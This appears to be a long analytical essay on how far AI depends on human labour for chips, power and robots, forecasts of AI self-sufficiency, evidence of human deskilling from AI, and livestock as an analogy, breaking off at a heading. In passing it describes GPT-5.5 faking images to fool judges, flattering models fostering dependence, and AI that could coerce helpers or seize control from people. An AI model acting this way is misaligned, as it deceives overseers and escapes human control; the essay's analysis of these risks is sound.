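A leading AI model runs on thousands of specialised chips. People are essential at every stage of making and running those chips, although machines already do much of the work.

Chip design is probably the easiest stage to automate, because engineers do nearly all of it on computers. Software has placed and wired the transistors on chips for decades. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two models designed three working electronic devices from scratch. People still decide what a chip is for and approve the design before a factory spends months making it.

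The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips in factories called fabs. Overhead robots carry the silicon wafers between machines, and workers rarely touch them. Yet TSMC employs more than 80,000 people. In his debate with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee guesses that machines already do most of the routine work in a fab, and that people are there largely to fix things.

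Much of what those people know is not in any manual. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable. She also expects that a capable enough AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

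Mining is partly automated. Driverless trucks have hauled iron ore in Western Australia since 2008, but people maintain them and do many of the other jobs. Some materials come from very few places. Most of the very pure quartz used in crucibles for melting silicon comes from Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene closed the mines there in September 2024, and production restarted about two weeks later, after crews restored power and cleared up the damage.

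Automatic controls match the supply of electricity to demand from second to second, and a solar farm can run for days with nobody on site. Repairs are much less automated. More than 100,000 people in the United States install and repair power lines, and after a storm they may have to cut through fallen trees to reach a broken line.

A data centre takes thousands of people to build and far fewer to run, but it still needs those few because hardware often breaks. Meta reported in 2024 that training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, mostly because of confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software restarted the training with little human help almost every time, but technicians still have to replace failed parts.

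People also decide what to build. Boards approve budgets, officials grant permits, and researchers choose experiments. Even at OpenAI, where agents now do many research tasks on their own, the staff choose the tasks.

Nobody has counted all these workers. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems, and would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track how the number changes. Deciding whom to count would be hard, because miners and technicians themselves need food, roads and hospitals. But even 40 million people would be only 0.5% of humanity. An AI that needed them would have a reason to keep them and the people who support them, but it might not have a reason to keep everyone else.

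### Measuring progress on desk work

AI could do all the world's desk work and still be unable to keep itself running, because people would have to mine the ore and replace broken chips. Progress on desk work has been much faster than progress towards AI that can maintain itself, and it is easier to measure.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects, including architecture, video games, product design and data analysis. They bought most of the projects from people who had found work through the website Upwork. Each project included the client's brief, any files it required, and the professional's finished work. The professionals spent an average of 28.9 hours on each project, and half the projects cost $200 or less.

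An AI agent received the brief and the files and had to produce the finished work. Three people then compared its version with the professional's, and the majority decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The index is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well as the professional.

Manus, the best of the six agents in October 2025, scored 2.5 per cent, or six projects out of 240. Those six were worth $1,720 out of a total of nearly $144,000. Many of the failures were basic. About 18 per cent of the AI submissions had corrupted files, and some were far too short, such as an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes.

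Scores then rose quickly:

| Date | Best agent | Projects done at least as well as a professional |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure comes from Anthropic. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the July results, shows that better models were only part of the reason for the rise. In July a second agent inspected the work like a demanding client and sent it back for corrections. Fable 5 also had a spending limit of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other new models. An employer could use the same methods, so the gain is still real.

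In the July tests, AI judges also overrated GPT-5.5's work by a factor of nearly three. In one project GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, and a judge could find this out only by opening the model and checking its shape. AI systems that ran their own factories would have to catch such mistakes without people.

The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. It can test whether AI can design a house, but it leaves out physical labour such as building one. It also leaves out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and work whose results take time to appear. Mazeika and colleagues therefore warn that an AI could score 100 per cent and still be worse than people at other remote work.

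More evidence from November 2026 suggests that AI had not mastered desk work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) called Fable 5.2 "almost" artificial general intelligence, defined as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. Mollick points out that this definition excludes most actual jobs, because using a computer is only one part of them.

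### When machines can manage alone

In another post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests measuring automation by what would happen to output if all the people left. Farm output would fall to zero because tractors and harvesters would stand idle, even though farmers would also lose most of their harvest without their machines.

Machines reach what she calls adequacy when they can produce something without people, however slowly. They reach parity when losing them would reduce output more than losing the people would. They reach supremacy when output would rise if the people left, as is already true in chess.

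Cotra applies this scale separately to AI research and to AI production, which includes the mines, fabs and power plants. She thinks AI is very close to adequacy in research and will probably reach it within a couple of years. Adequacy in production would come later. She expects AI systems that are better at research to create systems that learn physical skills from much less data. Companies would then still have to build enough robots and put them to work.

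### The state of robots

Many robots already work in factories, but most do narrow jobs in places people have arranged for them. The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived* reports a forecast that companies will install 619,000 industrial robots in 2026. It also reports that many manufacturers cannot find enough skilled operators for their assembly lines.

General-purpose robots are much rarer. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but this trend is unreliable because it started from almost nothing. Most of these robots can't do much useful work, and customers buy them mainly for research or publicity.

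*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their hardware. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and surgeons operate with them. An AI that could do every remote job, including those that need fast reactions and spatial awareness, should be able to control such machines too. Robots with simple grippers can already fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. If a $30,000 robot could work around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in six weeks.

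Lee also thinks robots' bodies are a serious problem. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, which is difficult for robots. It also heals after a cut. A robot would not be worth buying if it had to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor, however clever its software was.

Binder's examples show that machines can do skilled physical work when well controlled, but not that they can do it cheaply for years without human repairs. Human technicians maintain surgical robots. Lee's objection is therefore more relevant to self-sufficiency, since AI systems on their own would also have to repair their repair robots.

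### Factories that build robots

Even an excellent robot would take years to produce in large numbers. Denain and Rivière find that a new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid robot usually needs 20 to 40 of them, and the current world supply would cover about 500,000 robots a year.

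If robots suddenly became good enough at the end of 2027 for almost every employer to want them, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. They assume people still run the factories, and largely leave out the possibility that robots would speed up production growth by building other robots.

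The number of robots at work also depends on how long they last. If factories made 3 million a year and each robot worked for five years, the total would level off at 15 million. If each lasted only a week, it would level off at about 58,000. AI systems would need many durable robots to replace tens of millions of people.

Binder calculates how fast an economy could grow once robots did all the work, including building more robots. The calculation uses US government tables of what 402 industries bought from each other in 2017. Leontief, who compared workers to horses, invented this method in the 1930s. The method shows, for example, how much steel and electricity a machine factory needs, and how much machinery the steelworks and power stations need in turn.

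Today, people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, partly because extra factories would have no workers. A fully automated economy could build the workers too. If 1,000 robots and their factories could duplicate themselves in a year, there would be 2,000 robots after one year and 4,000 after two. Binder finds that output could double this way about once a year, or every 20 months if half of that output went to people instead of new machines.

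Shortages of raw materials would not quickly stop this growth. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even a large rise in its costs would have little effect on the total. Cheap oil would run out, but solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants could replace it. Without fossil fuels, output would take closer to two years than one to double.

Growth would be slower at first, because the economy has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* also predicts that physical production will lag behind software. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as it has trained one, but making millions of robots takes years.

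Until then, AI might make more use of human physical labour. According to *The Industrial Explosion*, people working under AI direction could increase physical output tenfold within a few years, before robots replaced them. This is the best case for the second reading, because AI would be very capable and still need human labour.

Binder and Cotra answer different questions. If people had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, since everyone could move to the tasks that machines couldn't do. But if everyone died, even one essential task that only people could do would stop production. An economy could therefore be 95 per cent automated, grow very fast and still need people.

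The tables also cannot show whether a robot can repair a lithography machine, which prints patterns on chips. Binder assumes that AI can do the work, but writes that nobody knows whether this will happen in 2030 or 2050.

### Estimates of when AI could be self-sufficient

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. In the debate, Lee gave a less than 10 per cent chance of this happening within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

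Cotra bases her estimate on the expectation that companies will automate physical and mental work at the same time, while AI becomes much more intelligent. She thinks AI companies and chip makers will compete to automate their own operations as soon as they can, because automation would make those operations faster and cheaper. She expects rules, habits and physical obstacles to delay this by no more than a couple of years. She also allows for a shortcut in which superintelligent AI designs microscopic machines that reproduce as bacteria do, and so doesn't need large numbers of humanoid robots.

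Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first humanoid robot with all the necessary abilities to hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable ones. He bases this on the history of earlier robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a company whose small delivery robots drove along pavements. They worked well, and he wrote that they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Similarly, Waymo's cars could handle 99 per cent of situations long before they were reliable enough to carry passengers without a human driver.

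He also thinks companies will have little reason to automate the last part of many jobs. It may be cheaper to let a simple robot do 99 per cent of the work and pay a person to bring it the parts. These people would be scattered around the world. For example, if AI needed a metal from a mine in Chile, somebody would have to be at that mine.

Lee's examples come from years in which AI contributed little to engineering, so they may be a poor guide to how fast robots will improve once AI can help design them. The Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in about a year, which is a reason not to assume that progress will be slow. But the index includes no physical work, and Cotra's forecast requires success at every essential step, including steps that are not very profitable to automate. Ten years seems possible, but there is not yet enough evidence from robots to treat it as likely.

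Cotra and Lee mostly agree about what evidence to look for. Both would watch how many humanoid robots companies make and how well the robots work. Cotra would also track improvements in robotic hands, and Lee would look especially at what the robots cost to buy and repair.

AI's dependence on people could shrink a lot before it ended. Lee thinks AI could in theory run a whole society a decade or more before robots could do everything, if people wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions. He expects this to take tens of millions of people and hopes they would refuse. Cotra wants to know when the number might fall to thousands or hundreds, because an AI could then coerce or recruit enough helpers, and everyone else could no longer stop it by refusing to work.

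### Consent to build

For now, AI companies need people's permission as well as their labour. In the American elections of 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided on 41 local measures to restrict the construction of data centres (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). Data centres lost 40 of the 41 votes (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota. Mahoney attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution (*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, 2026).

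The issue also mattered in statewide races. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) notes that Gina Hinojosa, who was elected governor of Texas, had called for a halt to data centres until the state legislature could pass restrictions. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat there, wanted to end a tax exemption for data centres that may cost Texas about $3.3 billion.

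These votes are an example of what Piven called interdependent power. If one owner refuses to sell, a company can buy land from someone else, but it cannot easily build in a town that has voted against it, even if robots replace the builders.

This power has limits. A company can try another town, and Binder argues that if a state or country banned automated industry, the industry would move somewhere more permissive. Most places have never held such a vote. The voters were also worried mainly about how data centres would affect their own communities, so they might accept one that lowered their bills.

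More importantly, these local votes, like any others, count only while people run the state. They could slow the growth of AI during that time, but an AI that had taken control from people would not need a permit. It would depend on their consent only if they could still stop it by withholding something else, such as their labour.

AI systems depend heavily on people today, but for work that machines might learn to do. Cotra thinks this dependence will probably end by 2036. Lee's median estimate for when it will end is in the 2070s, and he thinks it may never end.

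## How far people already depend on AI

Nobody would starve if every AI system stopped tomorrow, so the evidence can only show how far people have moved towards needing AI the way they need wheat or bees.

People use "dependence" to mean heavy use, deskilling (losing an ability or never acquiring it), or having no working alternative if the tool fails. Only the last resembles dependence on crops or pollinators. An accountant may use AI for every tax return and forget some of the rules, but her clients don't depend on the AI in this sense if they can easily go to another accountant.

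Surveys mostly measure heavy use. HR Dive reports that half of the employees in a 2026 survey by the software company GoTo felt too dependent on AI at work, and that a smaller share said they could not function without it. These answers show how the employees feel about their habits, but few of them have tried going without AI.

People can also lack an alternative to AI without having lost any skill. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a Swedish trial in which AI raised the number of breast cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women screened and cut radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. Two radiologists normally read each scan, so a programme that screened 100,000 women a year would need about 112,000 readings instead of 200,000. If the programme kept only enough radiologists for 112,000 readings and the AI then failed, they could read every scan once but only 12,000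 of them twice.

### Doctors who look for polyps

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths called polyps. A standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer. AI tools can raise this share by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

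Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that began using AI in colonoscopies in late 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, yet the share of these examinations in which they found adenomas fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent.

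That is a large drop in a short time, but no comparison group worked without AI throughout. The clinics also did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Poland had suspended its screening programme, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had without it a few months earlier. Deskilling could explain both results, but so could a heavier workload or different kinds of patients.

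Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. This time the measure was the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
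|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant gain or loss of skill in either group between the first phase and the last.

The Norwegian trial is larger and tests the question more directly, but it does not rule out a modest loss. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the measure excludes the smallest polyps, which are easy to miss. The Polish doctors kept switching between days with AI and days without it, so they might have looked less carefully without it because they expected it back soon, even if they had lost no skill. Sánchez considers the Polish result a signal that needs testing, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in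 Colorectal Cancer*, a review that weighs both findings, calls the evidence inconsistent.

### Learning with an answer machine

The evidence is stronger that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill in the first place. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The journal PNAS published the study in 2025. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised it, and they then took an exam without help. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, others had an ordinary chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4, and a third group had a tutor that used the same model but gave hints instead of answers. Teachers had supplied the tutor with correct solutions and common mistakes.

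| AI during practice | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% higher | No detectable difference |

The students without AI earned about 32 per cent of the exam marks, so a score 17 per cent lower is about 5 percentage points lower. When the researchers asked the ordinary chatbot for answers, it was right only about half the time, but its mistakes do not seem to explain the lower exam scores. Bastani and colleagues think the students used the chatbot as a crutch. The students didn't notice that they had learned less, which makes this kind of loss hard for people to correct on their own.

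Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect in adults after about 15 minutes. In their second experiment, which fixed a flaw in the first, 585 people worked through fraction problems with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. People who had used it solved 71 per cent of the last three problems, compared with 77 per cent for the others. Among those who had used it, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent, and people who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent. People chose how to use the AI, so the gap between these two groups may partly reflect existing differences between them. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers, so some of the overall effect could come from annoyance at losing the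 assistant.

Professionals can also finish a job without learning much from it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, which employs Tamkin. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. The AI group was not significantly faster on average.

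The four people who let the AI write all the code finished fastest but averaged 39 per cent on the quiz, while the seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65 per cent. These groups are too small to establish which habits work, but their scores fit the Turkish results. AI can also teach well. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a 2024 experiment with 274 people, those who got hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, and those who got no help improved by under 2 per cent.

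### Effects over several years

A quiz taken an hour after someone uses AI is weak evidence of what they will be able to do in ten years. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for longer-term effects in a decade of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics program. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving points on a graph, which early chatbots could not easily do. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27 per cent relative to graph problems. It fell by 31 per cent in high school and 9 per cent in middle school, with no detectable change among ten-year-olds, who have less freedom to use AI.

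The change in speed disappeared in supervised tests, so students had not simply become quicker at word problems. They had also learned less. On randomly chosen questions in supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. If 60 per cent of students would otherwise have answered correctly, a fall of that size would mean about 53 per cent did.

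This is the best evidence so far that AI has reduced learning outside experiments, but the records do not show which students used AI. The estimate for learning uses only 6,698 answers, and the true fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 44 per cent. Several of the researchers also work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

Stronger learners may avoid the loss. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Most programmers whose practice showed more signs of AI use improved more slowly, but members of elite teams did not. This may be because elite contests forbid AI and so select people who used it to practise more instead of less.

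All this evidence is about learning, and much less is known about whether people lose skills they already have. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that the recent experiments do not by themselves establish durable skill loss. An older case suggests it can happen. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes accountants who had used an automated system, with no AI in it, for more than a decade. When their firm took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The case involves both deskilling and the lack of an alternative, since a firm that switches off its software has to rely on what its staff remember.

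### When the systems fail

Outages test whether people have an alternative. On 10 June 2025 ChatGPT failed for many users for more than ten hours, after a routine update disconnected some of OpenAI's servers from the network. On 18 November a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of the world's web traffic, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many people for several hours. The known damage was mostly lost working time. People waited, did the work themselves or tried another chatbot.

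A better test is the longer interruption in spring 2023, when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for four weeks because of a dispute with the country's data protection authority. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Part of the recovery may have come from more Italians using tools to get around the block, whereas a farmer who lost every bee could not get them back so easily.

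AI that controls physical machines can cause more trouble. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street. When a car's software couldn't determine what to do, it could send a request to staff at a remote centre. This worked when a few cars needed help, but during the power cut so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind. Waymo suspended the service, while people with ordinary cars kept driving.

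Hospitals have had more practice with failures of ordinary software than with failures of AI. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Researchers later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they checked. Many hospitals went back to paper and postponed operations that could wait. The airline Delta still had pilots who could fly, but it cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days because its system for assigning crews could not work out quickly enough where to send them.

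These cases suggest that dependence on AI is still shallow, because the older methods exist and many people know how to use them. They also show how it could deepen. An organisation's fallback can cope with ordinary faults but be far too small if everything fails at once.

### How AI differs from crops and bees

Dependence on AI would differ from dependence on nature in several ways, and they do not all point in the same direction:

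| | Crops and pollinators | AI systems | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Nobody chose to need food | People choose to use AI, often under pressure from competitors | Easier to manage, because they can decide where to stop |
| Age | People have always needed plants | Most people began using chatbots after 2022 | Easier for now, because they remember the older methods |
| Ownership | Many farmers grow crops, and wild bees have no owner | A few companies own the most capable systems | Worse, because those companies gain bargaining power |
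| Control | Nobody can switch off photosynthesis | An owner can withdraw a system or raise its price | Mostly worse, but a harmful system can also be stopped |
| Aims | Wheat has none | AI may act on aims its users do not share | Worse, because it could encourage dependence |

Being able to choose whether to use AI is a smaller advantage than it looks, because competition can lock firms into using it. The fact that AI is new is also an advantage, but a temporary one. For example, doctors who trained without AI can work without it, but nearly all of them will have retired in forty years.

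AI models are privately owned, and their owners have already withdrawn some that people depended on. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct access that Windsurf, a maker of programming software, had to its Claude models, with less than a week's notice. At the time, Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. Windsurf found some capacity elsewhere, but it had built a product around a supplier that had its own reasons to cut it off. That August OpenAI replaced its older models in ChatGPT with GPT-5. So many users complained about losing GPT-4o, some because they had grown attached to it, that OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days.

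Emerson's equation implies that customers who could switch easily would have little to fear from this. Farmers have some of this problem too, since a handful of companies sell about half of the world's commercial seed. But a farmer can usually eat or plant the wheat in the barn, while a customer who rents an AI model keeps nothing when the supplier withdraws it.

AI could also make people more dependent without having any aims of its own. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that eleven leading models approved of users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became less willing to make peace with the other person, but trusted the AI more and were keener to use it again. If developers train systems partly on what users like, they may reward flattery without meaning to.

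AI has a large advantage over a living species because engineers can restore it from a copy. ChatGPT was back within a day, while India's vultures have not recovered after three decades. This advantage holds only if the copies, the chips and the people who know how to run them survive whatever caused the failure.

### Needing other people less

AI might also make people depend less on one another. *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence*, an essay adapted from a short talk, argues that the most important effects of AI will come from "superintelligent tools that serve human interests too well". People get advice, entertainment, help and company from each other, and if AI supplied all of these, they would need each other less.

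Emerson's example of the two playmates shows why this could matter. If one of them had an AI friend that was always available and never had to be given a turn, that child would have less reason to share with the other and might never learn to compromise. The other child would lose influence. The same could happen between neighbours, colleagues or spouses.

Some early evidence suggests that people are turning from each other to AI. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites where people had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it. The people who asked ChatGPT instead probably got faster answers, but their private chats don't help strangers who have the same problem later, as answers on Stack Overflow do.

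The evidence on companionship is less clear. In a four-week trial of 981 people, run by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, those who used a chatbot most were lonelier and socialised less by the end. Participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more.

People can also benefit from needing others less. A disabled person who can read letters with AI does not have to show them to a neighbour, and a wife with her own income can leave a violent husband. The essay's argument is strongest where each side depends on the other and so has a reason to treat it well, and weaker where one side could already do without the other.

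### Calculators, electricity and cities

Critics had similar fears about pocket calculators in the mid-1970s, warning that they would degrade the skills of "students today and for all future generations", according to Workshift's *AI Can't Augment What It Erodes*. In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart reviewed 79 studies of calculators and found that students who used them alongside ordinary lessons generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills, except possibly in the fourth grade, where sustained use seemed to do harm. Teachers had mostly added calculators to arithmetic lessons rather than replacing the lessons.

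People depend heavily on electricity. A blackout in New York in August 2003 caused about 90 deaths, by one later estimate. But electricity also runs hospitals, water pumps and vaccine refrigerators, and hardly anyone would give it up to avoid blackouts. City dwellers cannot grow all their own food, yet most people who move to cities do so for a better life. In the 1840s, people in Manchester and Liverpool died much younger than people in the countryside, but clean water and sewers later removed most of that difference.

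These examples show that losing a skill or relying on a machine isn't always bad. Few people now need to know how to shoe a horse. The gains from AI may well be as large as those from electricity, and in breast screening they have already begun.

The examples are less reassuring if AI can do nearly everything. Calculators took over arithmetic, but people still decided what to calculate. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* considers the objection that new technology has usually improved human welfare, and replies with Kulveit and colleagues' argument that institutions have served people well because they needed human work. Electricity never ended that need, since power stations and factories still required workers. Cities also became safe only after governments spent heavily on safety, so the history is as much a reason to prepare as to stay calm.

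### Keeping a way back

Four things would help people stop using an AI system if they had to: skills they still practise, more than one supplier, models they can run themselves, and manual procedures they have tested.

Airlines have dealt for decades with the risk that pilots who rely on automation will lose their skills. Bastani and colleagues note that the American aviation regulator advised pilots to use the autopilot less so that they would be ready if it failed. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their ability to control the aircraft by hand had lasted fairly well, even if they rarely practised it. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of where they were and noticing faulty instruments. Organisations that use AI should therefore practise judgement as well as routine tasks, since judgement may fade sooner.

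For beginners, the aim is to acquire the skill in the first place. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* describes a proposal for medical training in which students first build competence without AI, then learn when to distrust it, and only then use it under supervision. Those proposing it acknowledge that they have no direct evidence from medicine. Stephenson fears a generation unable to rebuild the tools it relies on, and would bring back handwritten exams in supervised classrooms. Such exams would show what students can do alone, but the ALEKS students learned less even though they faced supervised tests. Exams work better as a remedy if students expect them and care about the result. Another possible remedy, as with the Turkish tutor, is to give students AI that will not do the work for them.

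A second AI supplier helps much less if both can fail for the same reason. Suppose each of two AI services is down for 1 per cent of the year, or about 88 hours. If their failures were independent, both would be down together for less than an hour. But if a fifth of each one's downtime came from faults at a network company they both used, they would be down together for about 18 hours. The Cloudflare fault was a shared failure like this, and it hit ChatGPT and Claude at once. Users who switch can also overload the service they switch to. In June 2024 Claude and Perplexity went down shortly after ChatGPT did, possibly because ChatGPT's users had rushed to them.

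Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and run it on their own computers, so the developer cannot take it back. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek limited new registrations for its chatbot, blaming cyberattacks. Within days Microsoft and other companies were offering its R1 model from their own servers. An open-weight model also protects a user against a sudden price rise. But large models need expensive chips and people who can maintain them, and a hospital that has never run one could not start in the middle of an emergency. The model may also be less capable than the one it replaces, so the hospital would have to check beforehand that it was good enough.

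In March 2019 hackers locked the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with 35,000 employees. The company refused to pay them, switched some of its production lines to manual control and kept much of its business going, although the attack cost it tens of millions of dollars. At some plants, retired workers came back to help because they remembered how to run the lines without computers. A company that has used AI for forty years will have no retired workers who remember how to do the work without it, unless the company keeps teaching people to do so.

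## Does being needed lead to being treated well?

Butler thought machines would treat people kindly because the machines would need them, and he cited farm animals as evidence. Needing cattle gives a farmer a reason to keep them alive, but not necessarily to treat them well. There are many cases, both animal and human, on which to check whether need leads to good treatment.

### Livestock

Butler was right by numbers alone. In *The biomass distribution on Earth*, Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) estimated that livestock contain about 0.1 billion tonnes of carbon, humans 0.06 and wild mammals 0.007, which makes livestock about 60 per cent of all mammals by weight. Newer figures in Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) are nearly the same, with livestock and pets at 59 per cent, humans at 36 and wild mammals at 5. Poultry make up about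 71 per cent of the weight of all birds, but the true share could be anywhere from 56 to 86 per cent because estimates for wild birds are very rough.

This is a recent change. In the 1850s, wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as people and domestic mammals combined, according to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025). People and domestic mammals now weigh 1,100 million tonnes, while the Weizmann Institute puts wild mammals at 60 million.

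Chickens are the most heavily used animal. People kill 2,400 of them for meat every second, or about 76 billion a year, according to Our World in Data's *Every second, 10 cows, 47 pigs, and 2,400 chickens are slaughtered*. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026) uses UN data to put the total for all land animals at 87.9 billion in 2024.

*Welfare of broilers on farm* (Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues, 2023) describes how meat chickens live in the European Union, which raises about 6 billion a year. Most spend their lives indoors in crowded barns and go to slaughter at 28 to 42 days old. Breeders have selected them to grow so fast that many have trouble walking, which makes it harder for them to reach food and water. The parent birds have to live long enough to breed, so farmers ration their feed to slow their growth, which leaves them hungry for long periods.

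Breeding has also left meat chickens unable to survive without human care, according to *The broiler chicken as a signal of a human reconfigured biosphere* (Bennett, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), which reports that they weigh up to five times as much as they did in the mid-twentieth century. In one study, keeping them until nine weeks old instead of five raised their death rate sevenfold. The wild birds they descend from can live for 3 to 11 years in captivity.

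Farmers treat chickens this way because they need a quantity of meat rather than any particular bird. Nielsen and colleagues recommend keeping no more than 11 kilograms of chicken per square metre, while EU law allows up to 42 on farms that meet certain conditions. A barn of 1,000 square metres can hold 42,000 kilograms of birds under the law but only 11,000 under the recommendation. Even if crowding killed an extra tenth of the birds, the crowded barn would still produce 37,800 kilograms, more than three times as much. Farmers provide warmth, feed and vaccines because dead chicks earn them nothing, but they have much less reason to prevent suffering that doesn't reduce the barn's output.

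Chickens are not an exception. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) estimates that 74 per cent of the world's land livestock live on factory farms. That figure is uncertain, but the American one, 99 per cent, is based on better data. Some conditions have improved. The EU banned the barest battery cages for laying hens from 2012, after years of campaigning against them. Egg producers needed the hens just as much before the ban, so that need doesn't explain the improvement.

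### Honeybees and wild bees

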